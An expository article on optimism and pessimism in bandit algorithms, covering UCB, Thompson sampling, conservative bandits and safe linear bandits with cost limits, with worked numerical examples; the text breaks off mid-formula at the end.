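# Optimistic exploration and pessimism about cost in transformers that learn in context

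## Optimism, pessimism and learning from context

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a reward after each, and has to find out which actions bring high rewards. Most such programs learn by changing numbers that they store. In-context reinforcement learning instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and keeps its internal parameters (its weights) fixed after training. The transformer's input fills with a record of past actions and their outcomes, and a well-trained transformer picks better actions in a new task as this record grows.

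Every learner of this sort has little evidence about some actions. Optimistic algorithms try these actions because one of them may turn out to be the best, while algorithms built for safety avoid them as long as their cost is uncertain, because an untested action may do damage. Both rules are short formulas and are easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit problem.

### Bandits and regret

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines that pay at different, unknown rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version, which has K actions and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one action and sees only that action's reward, a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a fixed distribution for that action. A news site choosing which headline to show faces this kind of problem (the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks), and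 so does a doctor choosing among treatments for a series of patients.

Write μ(a) for the true mean reward of action a, μmax for the highest of these means, and aₜ for the action picked in round t. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always taking the best action:

Regret(T) = T × μmax − Σ μ(aₜ), with the sum running over rounds 1 to T.

If the best action pays 0.60 on average and the learner spends ten rounds on one that pays 0.50, those rounds add 10 × 0.10 = 1 to its regret. The formula uses the true means rather than the rewards received, so lucky rewards don't reduce regret. A good learner still accumulates regret, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

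A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated success rate can get stuck on a bad one, because it ignores how little it knows about the alternatives. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a learner that starts out expecting 0.5 from each. Suppose the learner tries the worst action first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action is now well above 0.5 and the other two estimates have not moved, so it keeps choosing the worst action. Further trials bring the estimate to 0.7, which is accurate but still higher than 0.5, so the learner can keep choosing that action forever.

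### Confidence intervals and a worked example

A confidence interval supplies that account. It runs from the observed mean minus a radius to the observed mean plus the same radius, and the radius depends on the number of trials. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees that the observed mean lies within

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent interval. Because n stands under a square root, halving the radius takes four times as many trials.

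Textbooks differ over the constants. Slivkins uses √(2 log T / n), which is wide enough for all the intervals to hold in all rounds at once with high probability. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 ln t / (2n)), which allows a smaller chance of error in each later round. The plain 95 per cent radius is too narrow for proving a regret guarantee, but it behaves the same way and keeps the arithmetic simple.

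Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B. It has tried A 100 times and B only 4 times. Each trial also has a cost between 0 and 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 4 |
| Observed mean reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Observed mean cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Radius | 0.136 | 0.679 |
| Upper bound on reward | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Lower bound on reward | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| Upper bound on cost | 0.24 | 0.78 |

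Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, but clipping the bounds to that range would not change any of the choices that follow.

### Optimism: the upper confidence bound

The UCB rule (for upper confidence bound) picks the action with the highest value of

UCB(a) = observed mean reward of a + radius of a.

Optimism in the face of uncertainty treats each action as being as good as the evidence allows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. The learner may pick an action because it has given high rewards or because it has hardly been tried, since either can give it a high score. In the example, UCB picks B, which has the lower average but scores 1.18 against 0.74.

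Slivkins gives a short argument for the rule. Suppose every interval contains its action's true mean. UCB picks the action with the highest upper bound, which is at least the best action's upper bound and therefore at least the best action's true mean. The picked action's true mean is at most two radii below its upper bound, so the regret in that round is at most twice its radius. Each pick shrinks that radius, so optimistic mistakes correct themselves. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB over T rounds is at most 8√(KT log(T²/δ)). No algorithm can do better than the order of √(KT) on every bandit, so UCB's worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

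If B kept averaging 0.50, UCB would pick it 30 more times, until it had 34 trials and its bound had fallen just below A's. If the true means are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, those 30 rounds add 3 to the regret. But four trials give very little information about B. If its true mean is 0.80, a learner that never left A would lose 0.20 per round, or 200 over a thousand rounds.

### Thompson sampling: a random draw

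Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each action. In every round it draws one value from each distribution, picks the action with the highest draw, and uses the resulting reward to update that action's distribution. The updates are simple when each reward is either 0 or 1. The belief about an action is then a Beta(α, β) distribution, which starts at Beta(1, 1), meaning that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β.

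Suppose the rewards in the example are of this kind. A has 60 successes in 100 trials, which gives Beta(61, 41), a narrow distribution around 0.60. B has 2 successes in 4, which gives Beta(3, 3), a broad distribution around 0.50. The draw for B is higher than the draw for A about 32 per cent of the time, so Thompson sampling picks B in roughly one round out of three. This is also the probability, given the record and the starting belief, that B is the better action. Russo and colleagues work through a similar case with three actions. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third have the same observed mean of 0.4, but only the third gets further trials because it might still turn out to be the best.

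Thompson sampling is randomised and not strictly optimistic, though writers often group it with UCB because both try uncertain actions. It adds no bonus for uncertainty. Half of the draws for B fall below 0.50, and in those rounds B looks worse than its average. Thompson sampling still picks B sometimes because B's distribution is wide enough to produce a high draw fairly often. On this record, UCB picks B every time, while Thompson sampling picks A about two times in three.

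### Pessimism: the lower confidence bound

Reversing one sign gives the opposite rule. LCB (for lower confidence bound) picks the action with the highest value of

LCB(a) = observed mean reward of a − radius of a.

LCB picks A, whose lower bound is 0.46, over B, whose lower bound is −0.18. The plain average also picks A, so the two rules agree on this record. If B's four trials had averaged 0.70, the plain average would have picked B, but LCB would still have picked A because B's lower bound would have been only 0.02.

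LCB belongs mainly to offline learning, in which the learner must choose using a fixed set of past data and can't collect more. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, explain that choosing the action with the highest average fails in this setting because a rarely tried action can have a high average by luck. They subtract from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. Optimism would make the problem worse, because optimistic mistakes are useful only to a learner that can see the result and try again. Chen and colleagues add that pessimism does little harm when a competent decision-maker produced the data, since the actions missing from such data are mostly poor ones.

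LCB has a serious defect when the learner collects its own data. An action that the learner passes over gets no new trials, so its interval does not narrow, and the learner passes over it again in the next round. If B's true mean is 0.80, a learner following LCB may never find out.

### Cost as a separate quantity

In the settings above, the worst an action can do is give a low reward. In many applications an action can also cause harm. A drug, for example, may work well and still have toxic side effects. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, give every action two unknown distributions, one for reward and one for cost, and the learner observes both after acting. In each round the expected cost must stay at or below a limit. They measure regret against the best choice that respects this limit.

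Let the limit be 0.30. A rule that is pessimistic about cost admits an action only if

observed mean cost + radius ≤ 0.30.

Like UCB, this test uses an upper bound. UCB adds the radius to a reward, which is optimistic, but this test adds it to a cost, which is pessimistic because a high cost is bad. Actions A and B have the same average observed cost, 0.10, but A passes with a bound of 0.24 and B fails with a bound of 0.78, only because B has been tried fewer times.

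To pass the test at the same mean cost, B would need a radius of at most 0.20, which takes 47 trials. It has 4, and the rule forbids the other 43, the only source of the evidence that would clear it. (Even UCB with no cost limit would have dropped B at 34 trials because of its reward, before its cost was settled.) A avoids this problem only because it already has 100 trials. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows one safe action from the start, and their algorithm can try uncertain actions with a small probability alongside the safe one.

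Among the choices that pass the cost test, the same algorithm picks the one with the highest upper bound on reward. It is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost in the same round.

Tasks with several steps need a larger framework. In a Markov decision process, as Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the learner is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. After H steps the episode ends. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost at every step and a budget d for the episode:

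maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d.

A robot crossing a room might earn reward for reaching the far wall and incur a cost for each collision. The budget covers the whole crossing, so an early step can have a high cost if the costs of later steps are low enough to keep the total within the budget.

### Caution about reward, caution about cost, and a balanced budget

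Three rules can now make a learner look careful: pessimism about reward, pessimism about cost, and keeping average cost within a budget. They are easy to confuse, but small changes to the example distinguish them.

Pessimism about reward does not protect against high cost. Suppose we add an action C with 100 trials, a mean reward of 0.80 and a mean cost of 0.90. Its lower bound on reward is 0.66, the highest of the three, so LCB picks C in every round, at three times the permitted cost. A rule that is pessimistic about cost rejects C immediately. Such a rule can still allow actions with uncertain rewards. If the learner knew beforehand that B costs 0.10, B would pass the cost test while its reward was still uncertain, and a learner that is optimistic about reward would try it.

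Keeping average cost within a budget is a weaker requirement than either, because it need not involve uncertainty. A and B both average 0.10, far below 0.30, so a learner that considers only averages has no reason to avoid B. An average also lets low-cost rounds offset high-cost ones. Nine rounds at a cost of 0.10 and one at 1.00 average 0.19, which is within the limit, even though the tenth round's cost was more than three times the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their problem with "knapsack" bandits, in which each action uses up part of a single budget for the entire run, so what the learner may do in a given round depends on what it has already spent. Under a limit per round, low costs in earlier rounds do not permit a higher cost later. A low average cost at the end of an experiment is therefore poor evidence that the learner avoided actions whose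 cost it did not know.

The same distinction applies to reward. Russo and colleagues propose adding caution to Thompson sampling by allowing only actions whose expected reward reaches a floor. With a floor of 0.45, B is allowed because its expected reward is 0.50. A floor on the lower confidence bound would exclude it.

### Learning with frozen weights

A transformer takes in a sequence and produces a probability for each possible next item. Used as a bandit learner, it takes in the list of past actions and rewards and produces a probability for each action. The system samples an action, observes the reward, adds both to the list and runs the transformer again. The weights don't change between rounds. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) call this in-context exploration when the learner is a language model. In one prompt, they cast the model as a fashion assistant for an online shop,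 name five items of clothing, list six earlier recommendations with a reward of 0 or 1 for each, and ask which item to recommend next.

A network with fixed weights can still learn, as UCB does with a fixed formula. Only the averages and trial counts that go into UCB's formula change between rounds, and both can be calculated from the list of past actions and rewards. A network whose weights encoded the same calculation would behave just as UCB does. Nie and colleagues also test prompts that replace the raw list with each action's average and trial count, so the model only has to choose an action.

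The weights come from training on many earlier tasks, mostly by one of two methods. Algorithm distillation trains the transformer to predict the next action in the full learning histories of another algorithm, such as UCB. A decision-pretrained transformer, described by Lee and colleagues, learns to predict a task's best action from a set of past interactions with that task. Neither method requires the network to compute a radius or a bound. If the transformer's record lists only actions and rewards, its input contains no evidence about B's cost, so it cannot be pessimistic about that cost in the way the cost test is.

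So we have to use a trained transformer's behaviour to infer which of these rules, if any, it follows, and the A/B record can serve as a test. A model that always picks B acts like UCB, and one that picks B about a third of the time acts like Thompson sampling. A model that picks A is harder to interpret, because the plain average, LCB and the cost test all lead to A. If B's observed mean reward were raised to 0.70, a model that follows the plain average would switch to B, but one that follows LCB would still pick A. If the model has the cost limit in its input, raising that limit from 0.30 to 0.80 would allow a learner that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost to choose B, but would make no difference to one that follows LCB.

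## Conservative bandits: staying close to a known baseline

A rule that requires each action to be shown safe on its own can permanently exclude an action like B. Conservative bandits relax this rule by applying the pessimistic test to the learner's total reward instead of to each action. The learner has a baseline, an action or existing policy whose average reward it already knows, and may try uncertain actions as long as its running total stays close to what the baseline would have earned.

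*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a little money from every click on its website. The manager suspects that different content would earn more, but the company needs cash to operate and can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10 per cent below its current level at any point. UCB might break that limit early on, when it tries every option.

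Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward and α the share of it that the learner may give up (0.1 for Zonlex). The constraint is

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀, for every round t from 1 to T.

Like regret, the baseline constraint uses true means, so a run of bad luck does not count as a violation. The constraint has to hold in every round, so an algorithm that loses heavily at the start and recovers by round T would violate it.

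### How Conservative UCB builds up slack

Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the budget. "Slack" is a safer word here, since a cost budget is something else. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, as UCB would. This is the candidate.
2. It works out a pessimistic total for the case in which it plays the candidate. Each baseline play counts as μ₀, and every other play, including the candidate's, counts as the lower confidence bound of the action concerned.
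3. If this total is at least (1 − α) × t × μ₀, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose A is the baseline, with a mean known to be 0.60, and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.54 per round. B's four earlier trials give a lower bound below zero, but rewards can't be negative, so the algorithm counts B as 0. A new run begins with no slack. UCB picks B as the candidate, but a total of 0 would be below the floor of 0.54, so the algorithm plays A. Each play of A adds 0.06 of slack.

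| Plays of A so far | Pessimistic total if B comes next | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
| 9 | 5.40 | 5.40 |

After nine plays of A, the learner can play B once without falling below the floor, even if B earns nothing. Under that pessimistic assumption, the play uses up all the slack, and the next play of B needs nine more plays of A. But B now has five trials instead of four, and its lower bound rises as trials accumulate. The algorithm applies the new bound to B's earlier plays as well. If B keeps averaging 0.50, the first ten plays of B require 70 plays of A in total. If B's mean were known to be 0.50, seven would be enough, because each play of B would count as only 0.04 short of the floor.

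Both confidence bounds here apply to reward. The learner is optimistic when choosing what to try and pessimistic when checking whether trying it would keep total reward above the floor, so its choice depends on its history as well as on each action's record. If all 104 trials in the earlier A/B record belonged to one run, Conservative UCB would pick B next, because 100 plays of A are worth 60 and the floor for 105 rounds is 56.7. With only 20 plays of A, it would pick A, because those plays are worth 12 and the floor is 13.5, although B's record is the same in both cases. Someone who saw only one of these choices could mistake the algorithm for UCB or for LCB.

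### What the caution costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round and has regret of at most the order of

√(KTL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with T. UCB would have the first term anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles it. A low-earning baseline also raises it, since each baseline play adds only αμ₀ of slack.

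The proof looks at the last round in which the algorithm played the baseline. The test failed in that round, so the slack from all earlier baseline plays was smaller than the pessimistic shortfall of the other plays. That shortfall has a limit, because UCB stops choosing a poor action after a number of trials that depends on how poor it is. This also limits the number of baseline plays. Each of them costs Δ₀, the gap between the best action's mean and the baseline's. Writing Δᵢ for the same gap for action i, the main part of the extra regret is

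(6L / αμ₀) × Σ Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ), with the sum running over the alternatives.

If the baseline is 0.10 below the best action, an alternative that is 0.40 below it contributes 0.25 to the sum, while one that is 0.05 below it contributes 2. Bad alternatives add little to the sum because the learner identifies them quickly. If the baseline is the best action, the extra term is zero.

A simpler plan is to play the baseline until the slack covers everything UCB could lose, and then run UCB unchecked. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that it can multiply the main √(KT) regret term by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), about 17 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. They also prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least order max(√(KT), K/(αμ₀)) on some bandit. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor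 of the best possible. The lower bound holds even for a learner that has to meet the floor only in the final round.

The algorithm also works if μ₀ is not known in advance. It must then set the floor using the baseline's upper confidence bound, because a better baseline raises the floor. The regret keeps the same order.

### Actions described by features

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to problems such as personalised recommendation, where the options change from one user to the next. Each action has d known numerical features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so trying one action also gives information about others. The baseline can be a whole policy, such as a company's current recommender.

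CLUCB (conservative linear UCB) keeps a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. As its candidate, it takes LinUCB's choice, the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then recalculates the total reward of all its optimistic plays, including the candidate, under the least favourable weights, and adds the known rewards of its baseline plays. If this sum falls below the floor, CLUCB follows the baseline.

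CLUCB's regret is that of LinUCB, which grows roughly as d√T, plus a term that does not grow with T, because CLUCB follows the baseline only a finite number of times. Kazerouni and colleagues present this as an improvement on Wu and colleagues, whose extra term grows with log T. The improvement is smaller than it looks because the constant depends on the permitted failure probability δ. If δ shrinks as 1/T, a common convention, the extra term depends on log T again. The constant is also large. With four features, δ = 0.001, a baseline reward of 0.60, α = 0.1 and the remaining scale parameters set to 1, the theorem's upper bound on the number of baseline plays is about 315 million.

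In simulations, the cautious phase was far shorter. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 actions with four features each, took the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB followed the baseline at first and then approached LinUCB's regret per round, which it did sooner when α was larger. LinUCB violated the constraint in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while CLUCB satisfied it at every α they tried.

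### Getting by with fewer baseline plays

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, ask why these algorithms stay with the baseline for so long. They ran a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true total reward, and its regret was almost the same as UCB's. So in that experiment the constraint itself added very little regret, and most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose estimates of the reward from past plays.

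Their algorithm therefore starts from the rewards that the learner has actually received and subtracts a single safety margin for all past plays together. Lucky and unlucky rewards partly cancel, so this margin can be much smaller than the sum of separate margins for each action. For four actions with 25 trials each, using the 95 per cent radius from earlier, separate margins add up to about 27 units of reward, while a joint margin is about 14. When UCB's choice fails the test, Garcelon and colleagues also have the learner look for the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, instead of going straight to the baseline.

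They tested both changes on 70 random bandits with ten actions and reported results for the one on which their algorithm had the smallest advantage. On that bandit, the joint margin cut regret by 43 per cent, the new way of choosing by 12 per cent, and the two together by more than 51 per cent. The evidence for the improvement is experimental, because their regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's.

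They also relax the constraint so that it applies only at checkpoints, as when a manager reviews results every few days. With a checkpoint every ten rounds, the learner in the example could play B in round 1, because nine plays of A would then bring the total to 5.40. As checkpoints become less frequent, regret approaches that of the unconstrained algorithm.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) drops the confidence bound from the test. Its method adds up the rewards received so far, assumes that the next uncertain play will yield zero, and checks whether the total would still meet the floor. In the example, it too allows B after nine plays of A. If B then yields 1, the learner can try it again at once. If B yields 0, the learner must first play A nine more times. The constraint covers the rewards received instead of their means, and it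 holds with certainty, provided that rewards are never negative and the baseline yields a known amount (or an amount within a known range). The extra expected regret does not grow with T. In the paper's experiments, the method also played the baseline less often than the earlier algorithms did.

The same design extends to choosing several items at once. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) uses UCB to pick a set of actions and a lower bound to test the constraint. Wang, Zhao and colleagues do the same for lists of recommendations in *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021), and again find that conservatism adds a constant to the usual regret.

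### A floor in every single round

All these algorithms let high rewards in some rounds offset low rewards in others. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, study a stricter constraint, which Khezeli and Bitar introduced in 2019. In every round, the expected reward of the chosen action must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Their examples are a recommender that should never show a user something the user will strongly dislike, and clinical trials, where one patient's recovery does not make up for another's poor outcome.

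Slack doesn't help under this rule, because every action in the example has to reach 0.54 on its own. B will never qualify if it keeps averaging 0.50, and even if it averaged 0.70, it would need 73 trials before its lower bound cleared the floor. The per-action cost test has the same trap, and the solution is similar to the small-probability trials of Pacchiano and colleagues. Moradipari and colleagues assume that any mixture of two actions is also an action, as with doses of a drug. Until their learner knows enough, it plays the baseline shifted slightly in a random direction. If the random part never has a negative expected reward, a mixture of 90 per cent baseline and 10 per cent random action has an expected reward of at least 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. This just meets the floor, and the outcome still gives the learner information about the unknown weights.

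Once the learner has enough data in all directions, it restricts itself to actions whose lowest plausible reward reaches the floor and chooses among them by Thompson sampling or UCB. It makes at most on the order of log T cautious plays, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis, and the UCB version's regret is still on the order of √T log T. The stricter rule therefore does not change how regret grows with T, but the result requires that the learner can make small changes to the baseline, which is impossible when choosing between two unrelated drugs.

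### Lost reward and lasting harm

The constraint used by Moradipari and colleagues sets a floor on the expected reward, so their claim that it keeps the experiment from harming any single patient is too strong. A treatment that succeeds with probability 0.54 meets a floor of 0.54 and still fails for about 46 patients in 100.

The cumulative constraint protects individual rounds even less, and its protection weakens as slack builds up. After 9,000 plays of A, the learner has enough slack for 1,000 consecutive plays that earn nothing. UCB would normally abandon such an action much sooner, but the constraint would not force it to. This may be acceptable for Zonlex, since a later click is worth about as much as one lost today. The constraint makes no sense for a drug whose first dose can kill, because later successes cannot make up for a death.

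Neither constraint covers harm that the reward leaves out. Action C from the earlier example, whose cost is three times the limit, immediately passes both the cumulative and the stage-wise test because its lower bound on reward is 0.66. When C's reward is counted at this lower bound, each play of C adds 0.12 of slack under the cumulative test, twice as much as a play of the baseline.

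## Linear bandits with unknown costs

To exclude an action like C, the learner needs a limit on cost itself, and it has to estimate each action's cost from experience, as it does each action's reward.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, set out an early version of this problem, in which every action played must satisfy a linear constraint with high probability. In their version, the same unknown weights determine reward and cost. Later work mostly gives cost its own weights, so that for an action with features x₁ to x_d,

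expected reward = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d

expected cost = φ₁x₁ + … + φ_d x_d, which must be at most τ in every round.

The learner knows the limit τ but neither set of weights. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives the example of a drug-cocktail trial. The features are the doses of d drugs, the reward is the cocktail's benefit, and the cost might be the drop in a patient's liver-function score. A weak cocktail gives evidence about a strong one, so the learner can study a risky action without taking it. This is impossible in the A/B example because trials of A reveal nothing about B.

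### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Pacchiano and colleagues call their algorithm OPLB, for optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit. It chooses among policies, each of which assigns a probability to every action. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates θ and φ from past rewards and costs by regularised least squares.
2. It builds a confidence set around each estimate.
3. For each policy, it calculates the highest expected reward that any θ in the first set allows, and the highest expected cost that any φ in the second set allows.
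4. It discards every policy whose highest plausible cost exceeds τ.
5. From the policies that remain, it takes the one with the highest plausible reward, draws an action from it and records the outcome.

For a single action with feature vector x, the radius around its estimated reward or cost has the form

β √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where Σ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over all past actions, and β grows roughly as √(d log t). The radius is small in directions that past actions have covered and large in the others. If each action had a single feature of its own, an action with n trials would have a radius of about β/√n, as in UCB.

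With probability at least 1 − δ, the true φ lies in its confidence set in all rounds simultaneously. When this holds, every policy that remains after step 4 stays within the limit.

### The known safe action and what mixing permits

At the start, the confidence sets are so wide that step 4 could discard every policy. Pacchiano and colleagues prevent this by assuming a safe action whose cost c₀ is known and lies below τ, so the policy that always plays it passes the test in every round. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) note in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* that no learner can guarantee zero violations without such prior knowledge. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly assumes, for multi-step tasks, that the learner knows a strictly safe policy.

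The safe action also makes exploration possible. If U is the upper bound on an uncertain action's cost, a policy can play that action with probability p as long as pU + (1 − p)c₀ ≤ τ, which gives

p ≤ (τ − c₀) / (U − c₀).

Suppose A's cost is known to be 0.10 and the limit is 0.30. B's observed mean cost is also 0.10, so U − c₀ equals B's radius.

| Trials of B | Radius | Largest permitted share of B |
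|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.679 | 29% |
| 16 | 0.340 | 59% |
| 47 | 0.198 | 100% |

Under the strict test for single actions, the learner never tries B again after its fourth trial. If it instead mixes in B as often as the limit allows, and B's cost keeps averaging 0.10, it needs about 67 rounds on average to complete the 43 missing trials.

B's share is 29 per cent when the learner knows A's cost. If the learner had only A's record of 100 trials, it would have to count A's cost as 0.236, and B's share would fall to 12 per cent. When c₀ is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner play only the safe action until it has established that the action's cost is clearly below the limit. With a gap of 0.20 and a run of 100,000 rounds, this phase lasts between about 4,600 and 18,400 rounds by their formulas.

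When the actions are separate options rather than mixtures of features, step 5 becomes a small linear program. This program always has a solution that uses at most two actions, so the learner can find it by checking single actions and pairs.

### Why the reward bonus has to grow

UCB's regret argument relies on the chosen option having a score at least as high as the best option's true value. Pessimism about cost can break this condition, because step 4 may discard the best policy.

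Suppose B's true mean reward is 0.90 and its true cost is 0.10, so the best policy is to play B every time. After four trials with an average reward of 0.50, B's upper bound is 1.18, which is optimistic enough. But the learner may play B only 29 per cent of the time, and the mixture scores only

0.295 × 1.18 + 0.705 × 0.74 = 0.87.

This is below 0.90, so the learner is no longer optimistic about the problem as a whole.

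Pacchiano and colleagues correct this by multiplying the reward radius by a factor α and leaving the cost radius as it is. Their proof takes the discarded best policy and mixes it with the safe action until the mixture just passes the cost test. Let r* be the best policy's expected reward and w its radius. Its pessimistic cost is at most 2w above its true cost, so its share of the mixture is at least

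η = (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2w).

The mixture's optimistic reward is at least η × (r* + (α − 1)w). This is no lower than r* if (τ − c₀)(α − 1) ≥ 2r*. Since r* is at most 1, it is enough to set

α = 1 + 2 / (τ − c₀).

In the example α is 11, so B's score rises to 0.50 + 11 × 0.679 = 7.97, far above any possible reward. If B keeps averaging 0.50 and A's record stays at 100 trials, plain UCB stops choosing B after 34 trials, but the larger bonus keeps B ahead until B has had 88 trials. A learner that is cautious about cost in this way keeps exploring for reward longer than one with no cost limit.

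### Regret and the gap below the limit

The enlarged bonus carries over into the regret. Leaving out logarithmic factors, OPLB's regret is at most of order

d√T / (τ − c₀).

For K separate actions, a specialised version improves the regret bound to √(KT) / (τ − c₀). If A cost 0.28 instead of 0.10, the gap τ − c₀ would shrink from 0.20 to 0.02, the factor α would rise from 11 to 101, and B's initial share would fall to 4 per cent.

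Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that, on some bandit with K actions, every algorithm that respects the limit has regret of at least order

max( √(KT), 1 / (τ − c₀)² ).

The second term comes from comparing two bandits that share a high-reward action. The action's cost is above the limit in one bandit and below it in the other, by amounts proportional to the gap τ − c₀. Telling the two bandits apart takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² trials, and the learner loses reward during those trials.

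The two bounds don't match. In the upper bound, the effect of a small gap multiplies √T, so it lasts for the whole run, while in the lower bound it adds a term that doesn't grow with T. The proofs don't settle whether a better algorithm could make this effect fade over time. The paper's simulations, with four actions and a zero-cost safe action, follow the general direction of the bounds. Regret rose as the limit tightened, and the learner still stayed within the limit.

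### Choosing a direction before choosing a dose

OPLB applies the same factor α in every round, however much the learner knows about costs. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids this factor when the learner can scale any action down towards zero, as with the dose of a drug. A zero dose has zero cost, so it serves as the safe action.

The ROFUL algorithm first selects the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose lower bound on cost is within the limit. It then scales this action down until its upper bound on cost is also within the limit, and plays the result. If the actions are doses of drugs, ROFUL chooses the drug using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, then sets the dose using a pessimistic estimate of cost.

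Suppose the limit is 0.30 and a full dose has an estimated cost of 0.40 with a radius of 0.20. The lower bound of 0.20 makes the full dose a candidate, but the learner gives only half of it because the upper bound is 0.60. If the radius shrinks to 0.05, the largest candidate is 86 per cent of a full dose, and the largest dose the learner will give is 67 per cent. As the radius shrinks further, both figures approach 75 per cent, the largest safe dose if the estimate is right.

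As long as the confidence sets contain the true parameters, the best safe action is among the candidates, so the first step is optimistic without an enlarged bonus. Caution reduces reward only through the scaling, and this loss decreases as the radius shrinks.

ROFUL's regret is of order d√T, the same as OPLB's. If every safe action in a wrong direction is worse than the best action by at least Δ, a variant that knows Δ has regret of order d²/Δ + √T. The √T term remains because the learner still has to find the largest safe dose after it has found the right drug. Hutchinson and colleagues show that an algorithm with an enlarged bonus can match this bound too, so ROFUL's advantage over the older approach is mostly practical. It performs better in simulations, especially when the constraint is not very restrictive. For a finite number of directions, a second algorithm in the same paper lowers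 the order of the regret to √(dT).

### Thompson sampling under a cost limit

With a continuous set of actions, UCB has to search over actions and plausible reward weights together, which is slow. Thompson sampling draws one set of weights and only has to find the best action for those weights. Moradipari and colleagues chose it for this reason in their work on stage-wise constraints. They show that their method also handles a constraint with its own unknown weights if the learner observes the constraint's value after each round. Safe-LTS, a related algorithm by Moradipari and others, uses Thompson sampling with an upper limit on cost. It draws the reward weights at random but checks cost against the limit with a pessimistic confidence bound.

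If the learner simply drew the cost weights at random too, some draws would make a dangerous action look cheap, and the learner would play it. Gangrade and Saligrama solve this with S-COLTS, which has three stages:

1. The learner plays the known safe action until it has a reliable estimate of how far that action's cost lies below the limit.
2. In each later round, it adds random noise to its reward and cost estimates and finds the best action that the altered costs permit. (It returns to the safe action whenever its estimate of that action's cost is still too uncertain.)
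3. It moves from this action towards the safe one until the upper bound on cost meets the limit, and plays the result.

The guarantee of zero violations comes from the last stage, so it holds however large the noise is. The random draw affects only which action the learner moves towards.

The noise must still be reasonably likely to make the best action look good. Suppose there are ten constraints, each with independent noise that has an even chance of lowering the best action's apparent cost. All ten would be lowered together in only about one round in a thousand. Gangrade and Saligrama instead use one random vector, which they add to the reward weights and subtract from the weights of every cost. A draw that raises the best action's apparent reward then also lowers its apparent cost on every constraint, and the probability of such a draw does not shrink as the number of constraints grows.

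S-COLTS has regret of order

(1 + Δ₀ / (τ − c₀)) × √(d³T),

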